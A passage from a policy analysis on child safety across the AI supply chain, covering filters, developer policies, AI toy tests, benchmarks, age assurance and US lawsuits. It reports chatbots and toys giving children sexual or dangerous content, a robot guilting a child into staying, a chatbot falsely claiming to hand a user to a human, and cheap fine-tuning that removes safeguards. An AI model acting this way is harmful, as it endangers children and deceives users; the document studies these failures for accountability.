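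A second safeguard helps only if it catches harmful replies that the first one misses. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in one of every 1,000 conversations about self-harm, and the developer's filter misses one harmful reply in ten. A harmful reply then reaches the child in one of every 10,000 of these conversations. If the app maker adds an equally good filter that makes unrelated mistakes, the rate falls to one in 100,000. But two filters trained on similar examples may both miss a gentle reply that agrees with a girl that she is worthless, because it contains no alarming words. If the filters miss mostly the same replies, the rate stays close to one in 10,000.

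The developer of an open-weight model has none of these tools after release, so it can only act beforehand, through its choice of training data and safety training. A website that hosts modified versions can delete them, but this only stops new downloads.

Shops can also act by refusing to stock a product. According to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before selling AI toys on its site and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The campaign group Fairplay said that Amazon had removed toys from Miko, Curio, Alilo, GoLabs and several other brands, but that it had missed a few and that nobody outside Amazon knew how it would approve toys in future. eBay had not taken similar steps when *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) was published.

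Amazon could have acted earlier without testing any toys. The coalition that wrote to Amazon in November found more than 50 AI toys on the company's American site. Many listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but showed an age setting of 16 to 18.

### What developers ask of app makers

Google has the strictest rule on paper. An app maker may not use the Gemini API in a service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" under-18s. This resembles the British design code's test. Taken literally, it rules out many popular apps for the general public as well as toys, because those apps have teenage users. These terms do not govern direct use of Google's cloud computing service, which may explain some of the toys whose makers claim to use Gemini. PIRG's researchers inferred from a Google case study about the Miko robot that Gemini helps to provide the robot's safeguards.

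OpenAI allows products for children but restricts what they may do. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services to promote suicide or self-harm. They also forbid exposing minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, shaming their bodies, promoting unhealthy dieting to them and engaging them in sexual or violent role-play. The girl's chatbot would have broken these rules. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with letting toy makers build on them.

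OpenAI used to review apps before launch, according to its list of policy changes. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their apps, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing every app would be a huge task today, but OpenAI could review only those meant for children. It already requires prior approval for platforms that resell direct access to its models.

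Anthropic allows minors to use other companies' products that run on its models, though not its own chatbot. Its guidelines for organisations serving minors list age verification, content filters, monitoring and advice for young users as possible safeguards. App makers must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and comply with children's privacy law. Anthropic is less clear about whether the listed safeguards are compulsory. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* describes them as measures it "requires". Under the guidelines, however, Anthropic may ask an app maker with many violations to adopt them, and may suspend the account if the app maker refuses or the violations continue.

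Open-weight licences vary in how far they restrict apps. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 with a policy that forbids harming or exploiting children, promoting self-harm and eating disorders, and ignoring age checks that the law requires, but the policy has no specific rules for children's apps. Meta can end the licence of a company that breaks the policy, but it does not see the app's conversations, so it would have to learn of the breach from someone else. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models the same year under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what an app may say. If FoloToy did switch to one of those models after its suspension, the licence would have given OpenAI little to enforce.

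| | Products for minors | What the app maker must do | How the developer enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Allowed | Keep harmful content from minors | Monitoring, loss of access |
| Anthropic's API | Allowed with safeguards | Disclose the AI, follow privacy law, add protections for minors | Monitoring, periodic audits, suspension |
| Google's Gemini API | Forbidden | Keep the service away from under-18s | Logging, review of apps with looser settings |
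| Meta's Llama 4 | No specific rule | Follow the general policy and any law on age checks | Ending the licence |

Developers also supply some safety tools. OpenAI gives app makers software to detect harmful content, though PIRG could not establish whether they had to use it. Anthropic may provide ready-made child-safety instructions for the model, and warns that such measures can fail. Its guidance also refers app makers to outside services, such as Thorn's Safer, which detects known and new child sexual abuse material, and a free programme with templates for smaller companies from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance. These outside services are valuable but mainly address sexual exploitation, so they would probably not have caught the reply the girl received.

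Developers can protect children much more thoroughly in their own products than in other companies' products. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the teenagers' version of ChatGPT shows no advertisements and gives the model extra instructions to guard against harmful topics and encourage users to seek support from people offline. ChatGPT predicts ages only for its own accounts, so the predictions do not help a child who uses another company's app. Anthropic defends this division of labour by arguing that app makers are "best positioned" to deal with the risks of their own products, since they control the design and know their users. This is true of accounts and parental controls, but the argument is less convincing for a small toy maker that cannot test how the model behaves with an unhappy child.

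### Tests of AI toys

The best-known evidence comes from PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The testers bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth, a small plastic robot, could not stay connected to the internet. The three were Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot), the Miko 3 robot, and Kumma, FoloToy's teddy bear. The testers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

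In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence or refer the tester to an adult. But they also suggested where to find dangerous objects. The rocket did so for plastic bags, the robot for bags and matches, and the bear also for knives and pills.

The toys behaved differently in longer conversations. The rocket still refused to discuss real weapons. The robot kept almost no context from one question to the next, so a tester could not lead it gradually toward a forbidden subject. The bear, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sex in graphic detail and introduced sexual ideas of its own, including teacher-student role-play.

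These results suggest that the toy maker's choices matter a great deal. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket probably also used an OpenAI model, yet it kept to its limits when the bear did not. The toy maker also decides how much the robot remembers. A short memory makes the robot a duller companion but removes one way for a conversation to go wrong. But nobody outside the companies knew which models the rocket and robot used, so a better model could also explain part of the difference.

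FoloToy's customers could use a website to choose which model their bear ran on. With a model from the French developer Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match, while reminding the child that matches are for grown-ups. The testers did not report asking the bear the same questions on both models, so their results cannot show which was safer.

Some failures point more directly to the toy maker. When a tester asked the Miko robot "Can I go now?", it looked scared, put its hands to its face and rocked from side to side. Another time, it replied that it would "feel very sad" if the tester left. A language model could have produced those words without special instructions, but only Miko could have given the robot a frightened face and connected it to the conversation.

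After PIRG published its findings, FoloToy withdrew the bear, then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range, according to Futurism. The bear later returned to sale. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). So a small company can fix such a problem, at least well enough to pass the same group's tests a year later. But the bear may have run on a different model by then, and PIRG's tests cannot show whether the improvement came from a new model or better filters.

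Two of the seven toys failed badly in 2026. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo's plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed" review after the first tests. Both toys' safeguards became less reliable as the conversation went on. Separately, NBC News got a plush cat from Contixo to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

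PIRG chose the toys and adult testers talked to them, so the tests do not measure how often a real child would hear such things. The testers thought a child was unlikely to raise some of the sexual topics in the way they did. The tests do show that the finished product can fail, and therefore that the supply chain's combined safeguards were inadequate, but not which company's safeguard was missing.

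Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) has the same limitation. Its testers used Curio's Grem, the Miko 3 and Bondu with accounts for children aged 6 to 13. They judged 27% of outputs unsuitable, but that figure depends on which questions they asked, so it is not comparable with PIRG's two failures in seven, which counts toys rather than replies.

### Benchmarks of replies to children

A benchmark sends a fixed set of prompts to several models and scores the replies. It usually tests the model directly, without an app maker's filters or user accounts, so it measures what the model's developer has done to prevent harm.

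Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) built *MinorBench* after studying how pupils used, and sometimes misused, a chatbot in a middle school. It measures whether models refuse unsuitable questions from children, on subjects including sex, self-harm and drugs. They tested six models under different sets of instructions, some of which mentioned that the users were children. Refusal rates varied widely between models. Testing the same model under different instructions helps divide responsibility between the developer and the app maker. If a model refuses only when an app maker tells it that the user is a child, the app maker has an easy way to prevent harm, but the developer has left children unprotected in any app that doesn't provide that instruction.

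*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, with 200 prompts intended to provoke bad replies, and found serious weaknesses. Human reviewers judged whether each model had complied and rated its refusal on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts were divided between children aged 7 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 17. This separation matters because an answer about contraception that suits a 16-year-old may not suit an eight-year-old.

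Neither benchmark closely resembles the girl's evening. She told the chatbot how she felt rather than asking a forbidden question, and a flat refusal to talk to her might also have been harmful. A good test of that situation would run for many messages and reward sympathetic replies that led her to an adult. A high refusal score is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats a lonely child. Both benchmarks also date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

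### How safeguards weaken after release

PIRG explained the bear's behaviour by quoting OpenAI's August 2025 acknowledgement that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so after 50 messages of friendly role-play it may be more likely to stay in role than to refuse. Safety training also probably contains more short exchanges than hour-long ones.

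Both the developer and the app maker can reduce the risks of long conversations. The developer can train and test its model on them, which would help every product that uses the model. The app maker can end the session, clear the memory or insert a reminder of the rules every few messages. California's one-hour limit under Adam's Law also has a safety benefit that its critics tend to overlook, although the bear's sexual conversations in 2025 all took place within an hour.

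Further training can quickly remove a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The model then followed almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened safety, though by less. A toy maker that fine-tunes a model to make a talking bear more cheerful could therefore make the bear less safe without noticing.

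GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may resist better. The more lasting difference is who can check the result. When an app maker fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, the developer can inspect the examples, test the new version and refuse to run it. When someone fine-tunes an open-weight model, only that person can do these things.

### A comparison that would locate the failure

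Benchmarks so far have tested only the model, and toy tests only the finished product. To find where a failure arose, researchers would have to run the same conversations on the same version of a model through the API with no instructions, in the developer's own chatbot on a child's or teenager's account, and in other companies' apps and toys.

| Model through the API | Developer's chatbot | App or toy | Most likely explanation |
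|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The training is at fault and nobody has made up for it |
| Fails | Safe | Fails | The developer protects its own users, but app makers have not added equivalent safeguards |
| Safe | Safe | Fails | The app maker's instructions, memory or further training caused the problem |
| Fails | Safe | Safe | Both companies added safeguards that work |

The second row would most strongly support a duty on developers, because it would show that they know how to protect children but do not pass that protection on. The third would support the Californian approach of holding the operator responsible. Testing the model in a fourth setting, with the app maker's instructions but without its filters, would show which of the app maker's choices mattered.

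Because replies vary, the experiment would need about 1,140 conversations in each setting to distinguish a 2% rate of harmful replies from a 4% rate by the usual statistical standards. Software can hold that many through an API in an afternoon. With a toy, somebody has to speak aloud, and 1,140 half-hour conversations would take 570 hours.

Access is a bigger obstacle than time. Researchers need to know which model and version an app uses, and companies often do not disclose this. The app maker holds the app's instructions to the model, while the model's developer knows what its filters blocked. OpenAI's policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing" of its services, which could deter outsiders who do not get permission first. A regulator could demand the records from both companies, much as the ICO obtained Snap's assessments. Researchers can test open-weight models without the companies'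 cooperation by downloading the original and modified versions and running the same conversations on both.

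## Whether a company can know that a user is a child

A children's setting protects only the users a company recognises as children. The ten-year-old girl probably gave a false date of birth, and a company that believed her would have treated her as a teenager or an adult. Laws differ on how far a company may rely on the date of birth a user gives.

### What the law expects a company to know

Under an *actual knowledge* standard, a company owes a child nothing extra until it knows that this particular user is a child. COPPA, the federal law on children's data, uses this standard for services not aimed at children. So did SB 243, California's first chatbot law, whose extra protections covered a user "that the operator knows is a minor". The standard gives companies a reason not to ask users their age. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot. If a girl types that she is 13, the company's computers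 store that fact, but an employee might never read it. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the meaning of "know" to depend partly on what information an operator collects.

Under British law, a company's duties to children depend mostly on who its audience is. The ICO's code applies if children are likely to access a service, even if the company cannot identify any of them. The children's duties in the Online Safety Act use a similar test, and Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) says that most services without strong age checks will probably meet it. A company that does not check its users' ages therefore has to assume that some of them are children.

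The Online Safety Act requires *highly effective* age assurance for the most harmful material. Pornography services must use it, and so must social networks that allow material such as encouragement of self-harm. Asking users their age never qualifies. Ofcom assesses methods on technical accuracy, robustness (whether the method works outside the laboratory), reliability and fairness.

The act does not require a service to set a minimum age or to enforce one with strong checks, and Ofcom notes that search services do not have to use such checks for any purpose. A chatbot that the act covers only because it searches the web could therefore admit anyone who claims to be 13. The company would still be answerable to the ICO, which fined Reddit after the site did nothing to check ages.

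Adam's Law lets an operator avoid determining users' ages if it gives everyone the protections meant for children. Under the signed text on GovBuddy, an operator that does this may not loosen the default settings, such as the two-hour daily limit, unless it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult. An adult who wants more time would then have to prove her age, so the option only postpones age checks for many adults.

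### How well the methods work

The most familiar method is a document check. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software compares the picture with a live selfie. The check is good evidence that someone is an adult but little use for telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, because many children have no photo ID.

The UK faced a similar problem in planning its ban on social media for under-16s, which will not cover standalone chatbots. At the government's request, Ofcom assessed which age checks work at 16 in *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). It accepts seven methods at 18 but only four at 16. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* lists the four as photo ID, digital ID, banking checks and face estimation. A credit card check, for example, works at 18 but not at 16. About 150,000 people aged 16 and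 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), published on a VPN review website. Many adults will also have to prove their age, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban*.

*Face estimation* software, trained on photographs of people of known age, guesses a user's age from a selfie, without any document. The Australian government tested such products in its Age Assurance Technology Trial, published in 2025. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, the trial found that errors are common within two to three years of an age limit and rare outside that range. A service for over-18s would therefore do best to accept a selfie alone only from people who look at least 21 and ask the rest for other evidence.

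The trial also found that the software consistently underperformed at an age limit of 13, the limit for the most popular chatbots. A ten-year-old is on the edge of the grey zone around 13 but far below the one around 18, so a face check would keep the girl out of an adults-only chatbot much more dependably than out of one that admits 13-year-olds.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ongoing tests of software that estimates age from faces. In its "Challenge 25" test, the software passes only people whose estimated age is at least 25, a wide margin above the legal age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best product in the May 2025 round passed about 17 in 1,000 underage people (margin of error 7 to 27). The test used stored photographs, so it didn't measure how the software handles children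 trying to fool a webcam. A threshold of 25 also sends most adults aged 18 to 24 to a second check.

Accuracy also varies between groups. The Australian trial reported no significant disparity by skin tone, but the Guardian analysed its data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Young people from those groups are more likely to pass as adults, and adults from those groups are more likely to fail the age check.

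*Age inference*, also called age prediction, uses a model to estimate whether a user is a child from her behaviour on a service. It needs no selfie, and most users never notice it. Ofcom left it off its list of methods capable of being highly effective. The law firm Wiggin describes the arrangement Ofcom criticises, in which a platform asks users their age and then runs inference to catch those who lied. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and thinks they may have missed large numbers of children on social media. It wants companies to replace or supplement them unless the companies can show reliable evidence that the systems work.

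Strong age checks are now common in Britain. Users completed more than 69 million at 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Ofcom thinks few children get round them, though children may not admit to it. But almost half of the pornography services that children visit had no checks, so children can go to another site. A child turned away by one chatbot could also switch to another.

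### What the errors add up to

Small error rates produce large numbers of mistakes on a popular service. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors, and a classifier correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 1 million minors and flags 4.5 million adults, who make up a third of the 13.5 million users it flags.

The company can set the classifier to flag users as children more readily, which catches more children but also flags more adults. The share of children among users matters as much as this setting. The second and third rows below use invented figures to show each effect.

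| 100 million users | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million minors; catches 90%, flags 5% of adults | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| 10 million minors; catches 95%, flags 15% of adults | 0.5 million | 13.5 million | 59% |
| 1 million minors; catches 90%, flags 5% of adults | 0.1 million | 4.95 million | 85% |

Whether these errors are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Protecting 9 million children may justify annoying 4.5 million adults if those flagged lose violent role-play until they send a selfie, but probably not if they lose their accounts. An actual knowledge standard leaves the million missed children without protection, while the ICO would treat them as evidence that children use the service.

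### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began to roll out age prediction in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how use changes over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the more protective version. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system judges to be under 18, in ChatGPT for Teens.

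An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can stay in the teenagers' version or prove her age with a live selfie or government ID through Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

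TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were placed in the teenagers' version, and one Reddit user who called the feature a "great way to force people to upload selfies". These are anecdotes, and OpenAI has not published how many adults it flags as minors.

The system also made the opposite error, at one point classifying about 12% of minors as adults, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-18 users a week, according to the same report. If the rate held for all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. The system may have improved since, but the error worried staff who were planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, which OpenAI then postponed.

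A later test suggests that the system can still miss obvious cases. Over a week, testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, writing about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenagers' version, according to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026). When the testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, the chatbot replied, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the accounts stayed adult.

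The institute campaigns for stronger protection, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. But the girl was harmed in a single evening, and a prediction that needs weeks of data cannot protect a new user that quickly, however accurate it later becomes.

Even when a company knows that a user is a child, its model may not respond appropriately. The testers used accounts registered to teenagers. When clinicians thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before ChatGPT for Teens launched and 23% afterwards.

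### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the phone or computer pass on the user's age so that each app does not have to work it out. The legislature passed it in 2025 as AB 1043 and amended it in September 2026. Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), it works as follows:

1. A parent or other adult who sets up a device enters the age or birth date of its main user.
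2. The operating system turns this into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app maker must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The law then treats the app maker as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

The fourth step closes the loophole in the actual knowledge standard, because the app maker can no longer benefit from not asking a user's age. This knowledge also covers the app maker's website if the user has an account there. An app maker that breaks the act faces penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

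Nobody checks the age that the adult enters. Ofcom would not accept a user's own declaration as highly effective, and it is unclear whether a parent's would qualify. A parent has less reason to lie than a child, but a teenager could set up a phone herself and claim to be an adult. The signal also describes only the device's main user. If a child borrows her mother's tablet, the app receives "18 and over", and the act does not make anyone liable for that.

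The signal's advantage is privacy, since the app receives an age bracket and no ID or photograph. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes the act as part of a shift away from age checks by individual sites, whose risks became clear when hackers breached the messaging service Discord. EFF dropped its opposition to the 2026 amendments after lawmakers exempted open-source operating systems, but it still considers the underlying law a threat to anonymity.

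An app maker must override the signal if it has its own "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different. The act's example is a parent who states a child's age in the account settings. A behavioural prediction would probably not be enough, since a third of the users flagged in the first example above were adults. If a child writes several times that she is 13, that is stronger evidence, but no court has yet decided whether a company must act on what a child tells its chatbot.

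For devices that people set up before 2027, operating system companies have until 1 July 2027 to ask for the user's age. The duty on age in Adam's Law starts six months earlier, so many devices will have no age signal to send at first. For users of those devices, an operator must instead meet the test in California's law on addictive social media feeds, which requires a company to have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor. Operators could then go back to asking these users for selfies or ID, which the signal was meant to make unnecessary.

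### Where the signal gets lost

The signal works best when a developer runs its own chatbot as an app. When the operating system signals to OpenAI, for example, that a user is under 13, OpenAI can close or restrict the account. If a child uses the chatbot in a web browser and never installs the app, the developer receives no signal and has only the age the child declared and its own prediction of the child's age.

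When an app uses a model through an API, the app maker receives the signal and usually does not pass it on to the model's developer. The act's duties fall on the company that owns the app or controls its hosting in an app store, not on the model's developer. The act also forbids anyone to request a signal unless the law requires them to, so the developer could not ask for one as a precaution.

The app maker may not be allowed to pass the signal on. The act forbids sharing it with a third party "for a purpose not required by this title", and nothing in it requires the app maker to inform a model's developer. Read literally, this would stop a Californian app maker from telling OpenAI which users are teenagers, as Snap did in Britain. The app maker could instead instruct the model to respond as it would to a young teenager, but that reveals much the same information. Lawmakers wrote the limit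 to stop companies from trading in children's ages, and an exception for safety would fix the problem without weakening that protection.

Without the signal, the developer could still ask app makers to turn on a children's setting for a whole product. This would work for a homework helper aimed at schools but not for an app with users of all ages.

The maker of an AI toy does not need an age signal, because it already knows that its users are children. The Digital Age Assurance Act sensibly excludes the use of physical products, since a signal could mislead a toy maker. Many toys connect through an app on a parent's phone, and the phone would report that the user is an adult. The parent can instead enter the child's age during setup, and that age should override the phone's signal. The model's developer still has to rely on the toy maker to tell it that the user is a child, but the toy maker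 can do that for all conversations at once, without identifying anyone.

The maker of an app built on a modified open-weight model must request the signal if the app is available in an app store, and then knows as much as any other app maker. The model's original developer has no use for the signal because it takes no part in the conversation. If a teenager downloads the model's files and runs them on her own computer, there may be no app to request the signal and no company to receive it.

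## Who pays under American liability law

Fines under the laws described so far go to governments. A family that wants money for a child's treatment and suffering usually has to sue. Adam's Law will let California families sue an operator over some breaches, but most claims will still depend on the older law of negligence and defective products. Under that law a family can sue any company in the supply chain, so who pays depends on which companies the family can prove a case against and which of those have the money.

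### What a family has to prove

A *design defect* claim concerns a feature that every copy of a product shares. In California, a family can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps the family of the ten-year-old girl, because the company holds the test results and knows what a safer version would have cost. The family might argue that the developer could have trained the model to agree less readily with unhappy users.

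In a *failure to warn* claim, the family argues that the company did not warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The family must also show that a warning would have changed what happened. In Florida, someone who ignored a product's label generally can't claim that a better label would have prevented the injury.

The first dispute in a negligence claim is often whether the company owed the child a duty of care. American courts have traditionally held that nobody has a duty to prevent another person's suicide without a special relationship with that person, such as a hospital's with its patient. Some families use a shortcut called *negligence per se*, which requires showing that the company broke a statute meant to protect people like the victim.

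Companies usually raise two objections before trial. They argue that a chatbot is not a product, which would defeat strict liability claims but not negligence claims, and that its replies are speech protected by the First Amendment, which could defeat almost all claims. Some also invoke Section 230, though it applies poorly to text written by a model.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and over, lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He left his school basketball team, spent more time alone and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the chatbot diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February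 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told one of the characters that he could come home to her, and the chatbot urged him to. He died by suicide that day.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The facts above are her allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to accept as true when the defendants asked her to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Conway let every claim go ahead except the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

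The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service, but Conway held that it was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report harmful conversations, and human mannerisms such as stuttering. American courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products, so a parent who blames a video game's story for a killing will usually lose. But a Florida court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product when an injured man blamed its design for distracting a driver.

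This distinction works well for a missing age check or filter. It is harder to apply to the claim by the girl's family, which is mainly about a reply. A model's tendency to agree with unhappy users could count as a design choice made in training or as the content of what it writes, and Conway did not have to decide which. Other courts have drawn the line differently. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but let the families suing them continue with negligence claims.

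Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive information, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" so early in the case. She found that the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social networks, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words that a model strings together express anybody's ideas. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether people make an expressive choice when they hand a decision to an AI.

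The free speech organisation FIRE calls this analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some merit, because a novel can be protected speech even if a reader reacts badly to it. But Conway left open whether a chatbot's replies are speech, and another court that hears a better argument could decide that they are.

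She also found that the defendants could owe Sewell a duty of care, even without custody of him, because they had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

### The claim against Google

Garcia sued Google, which did not run Character.AI, as the maker of a component, as an injured driver might sue the company that made a car's brakes. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the component into the finished product and that integration caused the defect.

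The founders of Character Technologies had developed the chatbot model LaMDA while working at Google, but Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that they first built the model behind Character.AI at Google, and that Google later supplied computing power without which the app could not have existed. Conway let the claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and helped to integrate it into the app. She said that using similar technology would not have been enough.

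Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies cause harm. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of such models, and the company had tailored its services to Character Technologies. She contrasted this with a 2023 Supreme Court case in which Twitter had given terrorists only the same service it gave everyone else. Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

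The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case, and the court dismissed it, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available, according to ABC 17 News. Conway's ruling is therefore one trial judge's view at an early stage, which other courts may follow or ignore.

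### Raine and the other ChatGPT suits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers, and that the company was negligent. OpenAI both trained the model and offered the chatbot, so the family does not have to work out which company was responsible.

Other families soon filed similar suits. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes one over the death of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. His parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep talking to suicidal users instead of disengaging, and that the chatbot falsely told him it was handing him over to a human. In early 2026 a judge ordered that Raine and similar cases proceed together, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports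 that, of the eight cases discussed in the motion that led to the order, five concerned deaths and only two, Raine and a case over a 17-year-old, involved minors.

In October, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. A widow suing over the same shooting has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company. These cases involve an adult who harmed others, so a ruling for OpenAI could rest on his crime and not affect a child's claim.

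### Suits by state attorneys general

Kentucky brought the first state suit over an AI chatbot in 2026, against Character Technologies. Its attorney general alleged in October that Character.AI's chatbots had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*).

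On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers and many identical passages. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, including to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent. The suits resemble earlier ones against Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

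The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. A deception claim is easier to prove than an injury claim in one respect, because a state can argue that OpenAI misled the public without having to show why any particular child was hurt. For the same reason, a win would do little for the girl's family, which would still have to bring its own case.

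| Case | Defendant | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia (Florida, federal court) | Character Technologies, its founders, Google | Dismissed in January 2026 after a settlement |
| Raine and the coordinated cases (California) | OpenAI, among others | Judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August 2026 |
| A murder-suicide case (California, federal court) | OpenAI | Judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it |
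| University shooting cases (Florida, federal court) | OpenAI | OpenAI asked for dismissal in October 2026 |
| Kentucky | Character Technologies | New allegations filed in October 2026 |
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | Back in state court since September 2026; the state wants ChatGPT barred for minors |
| Eight other states | OpenAI | Filed in October 2026 |

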